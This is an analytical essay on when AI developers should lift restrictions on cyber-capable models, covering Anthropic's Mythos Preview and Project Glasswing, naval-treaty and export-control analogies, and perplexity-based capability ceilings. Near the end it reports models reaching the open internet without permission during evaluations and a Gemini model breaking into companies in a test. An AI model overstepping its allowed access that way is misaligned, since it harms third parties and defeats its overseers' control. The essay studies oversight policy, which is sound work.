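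In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a critic that the company had had models of this class since February but held them back until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were in place. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). This is the closest public indication of the value of c for a real laboratory, but it comes from the company and doesn't put the loss in money. The project also had commercial benefits. Mint pointed out in April that Anthropic gained from the impression that its model was far ahead, and that partners would eventually pay five times as much for it as for Opus.

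### What outsiders could confirm

Anthropic built Mythos Preview, ran most of the early tests and chose which results to publish. It reported that the model produced a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites, in 72 percent of attempts, compared with under 1 percent for Opus 4.6. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* adds two caveats. The test covered only one of the browser's layers of defence, so the exploits couldn't have taken over a user's computer. Most successes also relied on the same two flaws, and when both were patched, the model generally made only partial progress.

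In June, the research group Epoch AI combined public results from about fifteen benchmarks into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Its report *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw, so the result supports Anthropic's claim about exploits.

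The evidence is weaker for the other half of the claim, that the model was also much better at finding flaws. Recorded high and critical flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing had provided up to $100 million of free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The curl project, which maintains heavily audited software for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when it tried Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage there probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgment of severity. That advantage helps a good deal when the people who check reports are the bottleneck.

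Security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He called the project a fantastic public-relations move, found it odd that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic refused to release details. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold them, since describing an unpatched flaw helps anyone who wants to exploit it. But this means outsiders can't properly assess a defender-only window until patches have spread, and by then the decision to end or extend the window may already have been made.

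### How soon attackers get a substitute

OpenAI was the first to come close to Mythos Preview. On 30 April, 23 days after the Glasswing announcement, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, but had done better on a range of smaller hacking puzzles. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start was disappearing faster than expected. Epoch AI later noted that some such comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Glasswing partners received in April was much better at writing exploits. By Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead.

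A hosted rival that filters requests helps attackers much less than an equally capable open-weight model. The UK institute, AISI, found that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In another comparison, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, released seven months before it in November 2025. The four-to-seven-month lag mentioned above comes from these two comparisons.

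A lag of four to seven months, counted from April, is not a sound basis for expecting an open-weight Mythos Preview between August and November. Both reference models came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI describes as two of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began, so the lag doesn't show how long open developers need to match such a jump. Epoch AI's seven-month figure doesn't show this either, because it measures how early Mythos Preview arrived relative to the trend for leading models, open or closed.

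Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that within days of GLM-5.2's release on 13 June, tests by the security firm Semgrep and reporting by the Wall Street Journal put it in roughly the same range as Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, at detecting flaws. AISI's comparisons put it several months behind. Both can be right if Mythos Preview's lead was in exploiting flaws, as Epoch AI argues. In that case, the restriction mainly protected defenders from people who needed a model to write exploits for them. It could not protect defenders for long from attackers who could find flaws with other tools and write their own exploits. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits, so people who needed that help were limited mainly by the model's ability.

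Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Constantin also reports that by October Anthropic was saying GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Anthropic is a competitor, but its assessment suggests that its own June prediction, that others would need 6 to 12 months to catch up, was too long.

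Z.ai planned to release the weights on about 28 August, 20 weeks after Glasswing began. *The Oracle's Gambit* found that a 24-week delay worked best, so defenders had most of that time before a near-equal to Mythos Preview was free to download. However, only the partners had Mythos Preview during those weeks, and Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Organisations outside the group benefited when a partner patched software they used, provided they installed the patch.

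Access can also leak. The blog Tech Trenches, a persistent critic of Anthropic, says that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. A leaked login is less serious than leaked weights because the company can revoke it, but any head start for defenders depends on the company keeping attackers out.

### Deadlines for disclosing a flaw

Security researchers face a smaller version of the holder's decision whenever they find a flaw in someone else's software. Publishing it at once lets attackers use it before a patch exists, but if researchers never publish it, the vendor may never fix it and customers won't know that they are exposed. Arora, Telang and Xu analysed this choice in 2008 and found that the best policy is to set a deadline that gives the vendor time to write a patch but still pushes it to start. By industry convention, researchers publish a flaw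 90 days after discovery or, if a patch appears sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Anthropic followed this convention for the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

Under the policy that Google's Project Zero adopted in 2021, a vendor has 90 days to fix an ordinary flaw but seven days to fix one that attackers are already exploiting. This is a rival trigger that works in practice. Once an attacker knows about a flaw, secrecy no longer protects users from that attacker, and users who don't know about the flaw can't switch off the vulnerable feature or check whether they have been hit.

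Even when an attacker is already exploiting a flaw, waiting seven days to publish it helps defenders, because other attackers have yet to learn of it. Laboratory A could copy this feature by promising vetted defenders a short final period before general release when its tripwire fires. It would be harder to match the evidence that an attacker already has the capability. Exploitation leaves traces in victims' systems, and a researcher who finds them knows that an attacker has the flaw. Laboratory A's condition, 3 successful runs out of 10 on a cyber range, shows only that a rival model could help an attacker. Disclosure also leads to a patch, which makes the published flaw harmless to everyone who installs it, while a released AI model can go on finding new flaws for as long as people use it.

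The disclosure system depends on attackers being slow. It works if they haven't already found the flaw, if the vendor patches it before they find it, and if reverse-engineering a patch into an exploit takes longer than installing the patch. *The Oracle's Gambit* cites evidence that AI has cut the reverse-engineering time from days or weeks to hours. A pre-release window can't fully solve this problem, because attackers can study every patch that vetted defenders ship during the window to find the flaw it fixes.

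### Who gets the early access

Somebody has to choose which defenders get access during a defender-only window, and they tend to choose large, established organisations. *Proposal*, a forum post, recommends making Glasswing-style early access a standard step before release. One critic argued in the comments that, in practice, a laboratory will trust organisations that powerful institutions already trust. Those organisations would then gain a capability that makes them more powerful, and everyone else would fall behind.

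The critic also doubted that vetting picks out defenders. Governments and companies that specialise in breaking into systems will pass the checks, while many of their targets won't. Skilled attackers have a strong incentive to pass or bypass an application process, but busy defenders may not bother to apply. Approving an organisation also doesn't ensure that every employee who uses the access is trustworthy.

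The post's author replied that the proposed two or three months of exclusive access didn't seem a large advantage, and that a laboratory could monitor a few dozen organisations' use of a hosted model far more easily than the whole public's. The laboratory could also rotate which groups went first. The critic had suggested that giving nobody access would do more for safety, but the author replied that this would teach the laboratory and the public nothing about what the model could do.

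Much of this reply depends on the early access ending. The critic conceded that the concern would shrink if the public eventually got everything the first users had, but insisted that a few months is a significant part of a model's useful life. In the Glasswing case, the public got Fable 5 without the hacking ability, and the critic expected that restriction to be permanent. If it is, the partners' advantage will last. Anthropic has since opened Mythos-class models to more security professionals, but they must apply and qualify for one of three levels of access.

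Two features of Glasswing count against the charge that it served only the powerful. Anthropic chose many of the June partners because a successful attack on their code could harm many other people, in most cases more than 100 million by its estimate, so their patches protect many people besides the partners. The project may also have worked against one very powerful organisation, the US government. Mint noted that the government has long hoarded flaws that others haven't found, including some in American software used abroad, to use against adversaries, and that every flaw Glasswing closes could be one of them.

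## How a trigger is written

Anthropic had named no score or date beforehand when it released Fable 5, whereas Laboratory A has written down its condition. Laboratory A's present restriction ends once another developer's publicly available model completes the attack in 3 of 10 runs. The condition specifies what testers measure, the threshold, whose model counts and whether that model must be publicly available. The threshold stays at 3 in 10 however far the field has advanced by the time a rival reaches it. How much access will follow is still undecided.

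Governments had to make the same choices about battleships in the 1930s, exported machinery during the Cold War and AI models for four months in 2025.

### Battleships and the treaty of 1936

In 1922 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan agreed in Washington that no battleship would exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a calibre (barrel width) above 16 inches, according to the treaty text on ibiblio. Britain, France and the United States negotiated a successor in London, but Japan walked out, so the drafters had to provide for a rival that might build the ships they were giving up.

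The 1936 London Naval Treaty kept the 35,000-ton limit on capital ships and lowered their gun limit from 16 inches to 14. According to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the lower gun limit would hold only if every party to the 1922 Washington treaty agreed to it by 1 April 1937 at the latest. If any of them failed to, the limit would go back to 16 inches.

Japan declined to agree, and the gun limit went up. The trigger was very easy to check, since it depended on whether Japan had agreed by a certain day and nobody needed to measure its guns. The text already specified the new limit, so the parties had nothing more to negotiate.

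But it came too late for Britain. Heavy guns take years to build, and Britain had laid down the first two ships of its King George V class in January 1937. Navy General Board, a site on naval history, attributes their 14-inch guns to the treaty's limit. The United States began its North Carolina class later that year and switched the design to 16-inch guns. An AI developer that needs months to prepare a general release would also benefit from early warning that its trigger is about to fire.

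Japan's refusal was also only a proxy for the size of its guns, which was what worried the other navies. By then Japan was designing a ship with 18.1-inch guns, and the drafters had made no provision for guns larger than 16 inches.

The tonnage clause was different because no event raised the 35,000-ton limit automatically, contrary to a common belief. Article 25 applied when a country outside the treaty authorised, built or bought a ship that broke the limits. A party that wanted to depart from the limits in response had to notify the others, stating exactly how far and why. All the parties would then consult and try to keep the departures small. Three months after the first notice, each party could depart from the limits as far as it considered necessary for its national security. The article set no standard of proof for what the outside country was building.

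By February 1938, members of the British Parliament were asking about suggestions that Japan was building, or intended to build, 43,000-ton ships, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1938). The treaty powers asked Japan for assurances, but it refused to disclose its plans. Tokyo explained that secrecy was indispensable to a country with the weaker navy, according to *Navy Strength*, an April press report in Papers Past. Britain and the United States invoked the article. France announced that it would not do so unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons.

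On 30 June, at the end of the three months, Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches, as the navy minister, Duff Cooper, told the Commons that day (Hansard). According to a July report in the newspaper archive Papers Past, Britain had wanted a lower figure, but this was the lowest on which the powers could agree. Britain said that for the present it would build nothing above 40,000 tons and hoped other European navies would do the same. It signed a similar protocol with Germany, and Italy joined the main one that December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

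Japan had laid down the battleship Yamato in November 1937. She displaced more than 60,000 tons before fuel. The other navies were right that Japan had exceeded the limit, but their new limit was based on a rumour of 43,000 tons and was at least 15,000 tons short of the real ship. Article 25 also covered gun calibre, and Yamato's 18.1-inch guns would have justified using it, but the parties did not know about them, so they missed this trigger and left the gun limit unchanged.

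The gun clause also fixed the response in advance, whereas Article 25 left it to negotiation among parties who each had their own ship designs in mind. One of them ended up with a limit it thought too high. An AI developer that promises to "review access" after a rival's release similarly leaves its response to be settled later.

Two other provisions are relevant to AI promises. Under Article 26, a party could change its yearly building programme if circumstances changed, but construction by other parties within the treaty's limits did not count as a change. Countries that complied therefore could not trigger changes in each other's programmes. Laboratory A's rule has no such exclusion, so it treats a rival that releases a model with strict filters the same as one that publishes weights with no filters. The treaty also expired at the end of 1942, so its limits could not become permanent just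 because nobody reviewed them.

### Foreign availability in US export law

Cold War export law contains a condition much closer to Laboratory A's. American companies needed a licence to sell many products to the Soviet bloc, and they complained of losing sales to foreign competitors with equivalent goods. Congress told the Commerce Department, in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which it tightened in the 1980s, to drop a national-security licence requirement when it found "foreign availability". This meant that the controlled countries could actually get the product from outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, so that the licence requirement no longer achieved its purpose.

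The department's regulations define both terms with that purpose in mind. A quantity is sufficient if it meets the buyer's military needs, so that American exports would not add significantly to the buyer's military potential. A few smuggled machines would not be enough. A foreign product is of comparable quality if it fits the description on the control list and resembles the American product in key characteristics, including function, technological approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life, so a copy that soon breaks down would not qualify.

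Quantity hardly matters for an open-weight model, since anyone can download it after one upload, but it matters a great deal for a hosted rival. If the rival's developer has little spare computing capacity, charges high prices or closes suspicious accounts, few attackers have the capability, however well the model scores. A comparable-quality test would require Laboratory A to decide which characteristics count, such as how reliably attacks using the rival model work, how much each one costs and how much skill the user needs.

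The Secretary of Commerce made the determination without needing any other department's agreement. An exporter could start the process by alleging that foreign supplies existed. The Secretary had to accept the exporter's written statements if reasonable evidence supported them and no reliable evidence contradicted them. The Secretary then had four months to decide and another month to publish the outcome. A company waiting for a decision therefore knew when it was due, which customers of today's restricted models usually do not.

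The President could keep a control in place despite foreign availability by determining that lifting it would harm national security. The government then had to publish the decision, the reasons for it and an estimate of its economic impact, and the President had to negotiate with the supplying countries to cut off the foreign source. If the foreign source was still available after six months, the licence requirement ended. The President could extend the period by twelve months, but only by certifying to Congress that the negotiations were making progress.

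In July 1989 the test led Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher to lift controls on desktop computers of the IBM AT class, which manufacturers in Taiwan and elsewhere were by then making in large numbers. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney objected to the decision.

In November 1996, by contrast, President Clinton moved commercial encryption products to the Commerce Department's control list and exempted them from the foreign availability test. He wrote in the order that exporting them could harm national security even where comparable products were, or appeared to be, available abroad, and that the government could not debate foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. He could set the test aside because the 1979 act had expired in 1994 and he was maintaining export controls under emergency powers.

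A government could make the same argument about AI models that find software flaws, since much of what it knows about foreign attackers is secret. The limits on the override were well drafted, but they ended when Congress replaced the act in 2018. For emerging technologies, officials must now consider what other countries are developing, but they do not have to lift a control when another country catches up.

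### The model-weights rule of January 2025

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Besides controlling AI chips, it required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Officials counted a model as among the most powerful if its training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.

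They exempted every model with published weights. They also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the largest open-weight model. The effective line, T, was therefore

T = max(10^26, C)

where C is the computation used to train the largest open-weight model. Suppose a company published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 could then go abroad without a licence, while one trained with 5 × 10^26 would still need one. Since nobody can recall published weights, the line could only rise.

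This rule applied the marginal-risk argument mechanically. An open model from an American company would move the licensing threshold as far as one from a Chinese company. The government would then stop requiring a licence, but the developer of the closed model could still keep the weights private.

Computation is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and it doesn't depend on how well testers prompt the model. But it is only loosely related to what a model can do. A week after the department released the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had trained it with far less than 10^26 operations. If a later open model of that kind had matched a closed model above that threshold, the closed model would still have needed a licence,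 so the trigger would have failed. The trigger could also have fired wrongly, because a wasteful open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would have removed the licence requirement for a much better closed model that had used 2 × 10^26 efficiently.

The new administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule, so the threshold never moved. It also told its officials not to enforce the rule, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements.

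### Benchmarks wear out

Laboratory A's range is a more direct measure of what a model can do than computation is, but benchmark scores have an upper limit. Once models solve nearly every task, the benchmark is saturated, and a better model cannot score much higher. In the charts in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, from the research organisation Forethought, scores on a mathematics test and a set of programming contests follow S-shaped curves. They rise slowly, then steeply, then level off. Over a short stretch, the same results can look like a straight line.

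A score of 3 in 10 is probably on the steep part of such a curve, where a modest improvement in the model changes the score a lot. A trigger set at 95 percent would be on the flat part, where models of very different strength get similar scores. A promise meant to last for years has to allow for scores moving from the steep part to the flat part. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that older benchmarks had largely saturated by the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If a holder had tied its trigger to one of those benchmarks, the trigger would have fired for almost every leading model since, whether or not the model could do anything dangerous.

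The holder can switch to a harder benchmark, but then it is choosing a new test after seeing its rivals' results. A better-drafted promise would name the replacement in advance, or someone outside the company to choose it.

Scores also depend on how testers set up the model. In 2024 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI hacking, scored 95 percent on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles at high-school level, by improving the prompts, giving the model ordinary tools and letting it try several times. Two earlier teams had reported 29 and 72 percent. The teams used different models, so the set-up does not explain the whole difference. Still, a trigger set at 80 percent would have fired under Palisade's test but not under the earlier two. Laboratory A's rule specifies ten runs but not how long each run may take, how much computing the model may use or which tools it gets.

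### Perplexity and OpenAI's capability ceiling

In an essay published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposes a measure that does not depend on any set of tasks. Developers first pre-train a model by having it predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. Perplexity measures how well the model does this on text it has not seen.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

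L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. L is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is e^L. Better predictions give a lower L. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.92 and 1.20, and L is their average, 0.94. The geometric mean of the probabilities is e^(−L), in this case 39 percent.

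OpenAI calculated its scores on a fixed portion of its internal code, which it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Besides the published figures, the table includes the average probability.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
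| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began settling open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki associates each step with abilities that earlier models lacked, even though the numbers look close together. The last row is an extrapolation, and he does not know what new abilities that step would bring. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that the last row is also not the limit he wants developers to adopt.

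He wants a common limit that developers commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. According to Exame, one milestone he suggests is an alternative to today's monitoring systems, which read a model's reasoning steps for signs of unwanted behaviour. In tripwire terms, the limit is a ceiling with a safeguard trigger. It would apply to every developer and restrict development as well as release.

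OpenAI adopted the idea as a company eight days later, on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a series of thresholds that developers may pass only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and wants to use it alongside other evaluations. The test for the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

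Altman added in a post that the limits "can increase over time" as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow. Unlike the ceiling in the 2025 weights rule, these limits would not rise because of a rival's progress. Nobody has yet proposed a way to measure the growth in human capabilities.

In its proposal, OpenAI gave no figure for the first threshold. It also did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes. Dario Amodei published his own proposals the same day and wanted a regulator to set the thresholds by law.

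### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki acknowledged four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* quotes at length. The one that most complicates a common ceiling is that laboratories use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. They also split text into tokens differently, which alone changes the score. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a file of 1,000 bytes, so that the negative logarithms of each model's predictions add up to 250. If one laboratory's software splits the file into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.00. If the other's splits it into 300, its log-perplexity is 0.83, and the second model looks much better even though both predict the file equally well.

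Measuring the same total per byte removes this difference. Both models need 250 / (0.693 × 1,000), or 0.36 bits per byte, where dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts the total into bits. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this unit when Microsoft published the MAI-2 Base score. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft's result is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft uses the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the test data.

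Measuring in bits per byte would not correct for differences in training data. OpenAI's test consists entirely of code, and Raschka mentions that developers are still working out how much code to include in the training mixture. A laboratory that trains on more code should do better on a code test without its model improving equally at everything else. If a common capability ceiling were set at, say, 0.70 bits per byte, a developer might be tempted to train on less code to stay above that figure and add coding skill afterwards.

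Perplexity also misses much of the progress made after pre-training. Training a model to reason step by step greatly increases its capabilities but does not lower its perplexity. As thezvi reads OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training. A perplexity ceiling just below GPT-4's score would have restricted almost none of it. Thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, suspects the graph's shape is partly a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Thezvi doubts Ord's explanation but thinks it possible.

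Another weakness is that log-perplexity has a floor above zero, at an unknown level, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Pachocki expects scores to fall more slowly near the floor while each small gain brings a larger jump in ability. Thresholds set at equal intervals, such as 0.76, 0.72 and 0.68, would then allow larger and larger jumps between safety checks.

Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Pachocki values it because lower scores have come with new abilities, but he cannot say in advance which ones. Perplexity is therefore more useful for setting a general ceiling, where the aim is to slow down before something unexpected appears, than for deciding whether to release a hacking model.

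### Three drafts for Laboratory A

Suppose Laboratory A keeps its present wording and plans to give everyone the unrestricted model when the trigger fires. A rival sells a heavily filtered service and lends testers an unfiltered copy, which succeeds in 4 of 10 runs. Laboratory A could argue that the condition has been met because the underlying model is on sale, even though no customer of the rival can make the model attack anything. If Laboratory A then released its own model, it would be acting on a false trigger and would be the first to give attackers the capability.

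The same wording can miss a substitute that matters. Suppose a developer published the weights of a model that, like GPT-5.5, failed most runs of the full attack but was very good at smaller hacking puzzles. Skilled attackers could supply the missing steps themselves, so withholding Laboratory A's model would prevent much less harm than before, but the trigger would not fire. Laboratory A can reduce both errors by testing the version that the public can use, fixing the time and tools for each run, and adding a test of single exploits. Even then, ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds.

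A draft based on foreign availability would avoid the fixed score. Laboratory A would release its model once likely attackers could get enough of a comparable capability elsewhere that withholding the model no longer protected defenders. An open-weight model that was strong on exploits would count, unlike a filtered service. But people can disagree about what is comparable, as they did over GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview. A reviewer who cared about finding flaws could have approved release in June 2026, while one who cared about exploits would have waited at least until GLM-5.3 in August.

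If Laboratory A does the review itself, the revenue it expects from general release may influence which reading it prefers. An outside reviewer would have less reason to favour either reading, but would need time. The Secretary of Commerce had four months, which would be a long wait in a field where open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year. By the end of the review, the substitute might be well ahead of the model under review.

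Laboratory A could instead use a moving threshold, as the 2025 rule did, and restrict only models ahead of the best open-weight model. Suppose it compares models by log-perplexity on shared test data. Its own base model scores 0.78, and it promises release when an open-weight model scores 0.80 or lower. A company then publishes a base model that was trained on an unusual amount of code and scores 0.79. The trigger fires, though nobody has yet trained that model to run a long attack. A skilled group could do that training, but most casual attackers could not, and Laboratory A's release would give them a model that already has it.

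Another company might start from an older base model that scores 0.90, train it intensively on hacking tasks and publish the result. That model could match Laboratory A's on the range without firing the trigger. With a moving threshold, the length of any restriction also depends on how fast open developers progress. Laboratory A's customers wait a few months for each model if those developers keep pace, and indefinitely if they stop publishing weights.

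Some of these errors would cancel out if Laboratory A combined parts of the drafts. It could use the range score as a default trigger, widening access 30 days after the public version of a rival's model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs under stated limits on time and tools. An outside reviewer could stop this by finding that likely attackers cannot get the rival model in practice. The reviewer must publish reasons, and the objection expires after six months unless renewed, much as the President's override did. On a fixed date each year, the reviewer also checks whether attackers have found a substitute that the range test misses.

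The text should also specify what access follows, as the gun clause did in 1936, and could tie the form of Laboratory A's release to the form of the rival's. A drafter can settle all of this in advance, but someone still has to obtain the rival's model and run it on the range.

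## How anyone knows that the trigger has fired

Laboratory A can run a rival's model on its range only if it knows the model exists and can access it. American physicists faced a similar problem in 1949, when they discussed giving up a weapon that the Soviet Union might still build.

### The pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed

In October 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. The advisers expected the bomb to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb. None of the eight at the meeting endorsed the effort. In the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), six of them, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that nobody should ever produce such a bomb. Oppenheimer later testified, according to Time's *National Affairs*, that the committee's opposition could not have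 been unqualified and permanent, but the text he signed included no event that would end it.

Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed that the president invite other countries to join the United States in pledging not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because instruments would very probably detect a rival's programme once it was advanced enough for a test. If a country broke the pledge, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs.

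They had recent evidence about detection. The Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and five days later an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust on a paper filter. Chemists found a mixture of isotopes that pointed to a nuclear explosion. Because the isotopes decay at different known rates, their proportions also showed roughly when the bomb had gone off. Time's *THE ATOM* calls the evidence indisputable, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

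American intelligence had done much worse before the explosion. In July 1949 its analysts named mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Soviet reactors and laboratories had been at work for years, but the analysts had no reliable sign of how far the programme had got.

Monitoring for tests seemed to suit the hydrogen bomb, because the advisers concluded that only a full test would show whether a design worked and that a developer might need many. A government therefore couldn't rely on the weapon without first setting off an explosion that its rivals could detect. But it could do the theory, produce the materials and build the device unseen. The committee gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years, so a country that kept the pledge might already be years behind when it discovered a violation. Fermi and Rabi could accept this because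 they thought atomic bombs would be enough in the meantime.

Truman didn't accept it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had advised him that the United States could not tolerate a Soviet monopoly, and his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, doubted that an American example would persuade Stalin. On 31 January 1950 Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb. They said yes, and he decided the United States had no choice but to go ahead. He was guessing what Soviet scientists would be able to do, since no instrument could detect what they were doing.

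In 1952, as the United States prepared its first full test of a hydrogen bomb, a State Department panel chaired by Oppenheimer made a narrower proposal to postpone the test and seek an agreement that nobody would test one. Both sides could have continued their research, and each could have checked compliance from its own territory by watching for explosions. Truman's national security advisers rejected the idea, and the United States tested a bomb of about 10 megatons on 1 November.

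Historians still dispute whether Stalin would have held back. McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary, later argued that the United States had missed a real chance in 1952. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the 1949 advisers were basically right. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness and gone ahead anyway. Sakharov's group had begun work in 1948, before Truman's decision.

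Sakharov's account is strong evidence against the 1949 pledge, which Stalin could have broken in secret for years. It is weaker against the 1952 proposal to ban testing, because Stalin would have had to test to break the ban, and the United States would probably have known within days and had its own device ready. The Soviet Union didn't test a bomb of the American type until November 1955. Test detection has limits, and during the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 experts argued over which underground explosions they could tell from earthquakes. Even so, both sides could observe each other's tests far better than the research that led to them.

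### What outsiders can see of a rival's AI

A rival AI developer can run the 32-step attack on its own range as often as it likes without anyone outside noticing. The nearest equivalent to the explosion is the model's release.

After a release, the most direct check is to test the rival's public model. Laboratory A can open an account, connect the model to its cyber range and count the successful attacks, but it will be testing the model together with the rival's filters. If the model refuses to attack, Laboratory A learns that the filters withstood its own attempts, not what attackers could do if they later got past them. The rival may close the account, since simulated attacks look much like real ones, or update the model without changing its name. If the rival admits only vetted partners, it may not admit a competitor.

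Open weights remove these obstacles. Testers can keep an unchanging copy, remove its refusals, train it further and repeat the attack as often as their budget allows. But attackers can download the model as soon as testers can. A notice period like Z.ai's two weeks for GLM-5.3 helps outside testers only if the developer gives them access to the model before release. Early scores also tend to be too low, because users keep improving an open model with better tools and more training.

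Companies know more than any outsider about models they haven't released, and some publish part of what they know. In August 2026, Anthropic's public Risk Report, its periodic account of the dangers its models pose, stated that AI was making the company's research much faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. Readers of the public report could learn that Anthropic hadn't reached a threshold of two, but not how close it was.

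Published reports can also contain mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". The survey was part of the evidence that Anthropic's models could not automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the report, and it judged the report's own evidence inadequate.

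A company may not know what its own models have done. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet without permission. One dated from January, and the company didn't find it until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Other companies have been slow to publish what they knew. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and Google didn't disclose this until September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*.

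Government evaluators can sometimes test models that competitors can't reach. AISI, which has no model to sell, compared GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, for example. But this access has mostly depended on the companies' agreement, as it does under the US framework of June 2026. Neither British nor American testers can make a Chinese developer hand over an unreleased model. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Dario Amodei has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, and for risk assessments that also cover the models companies use internally.

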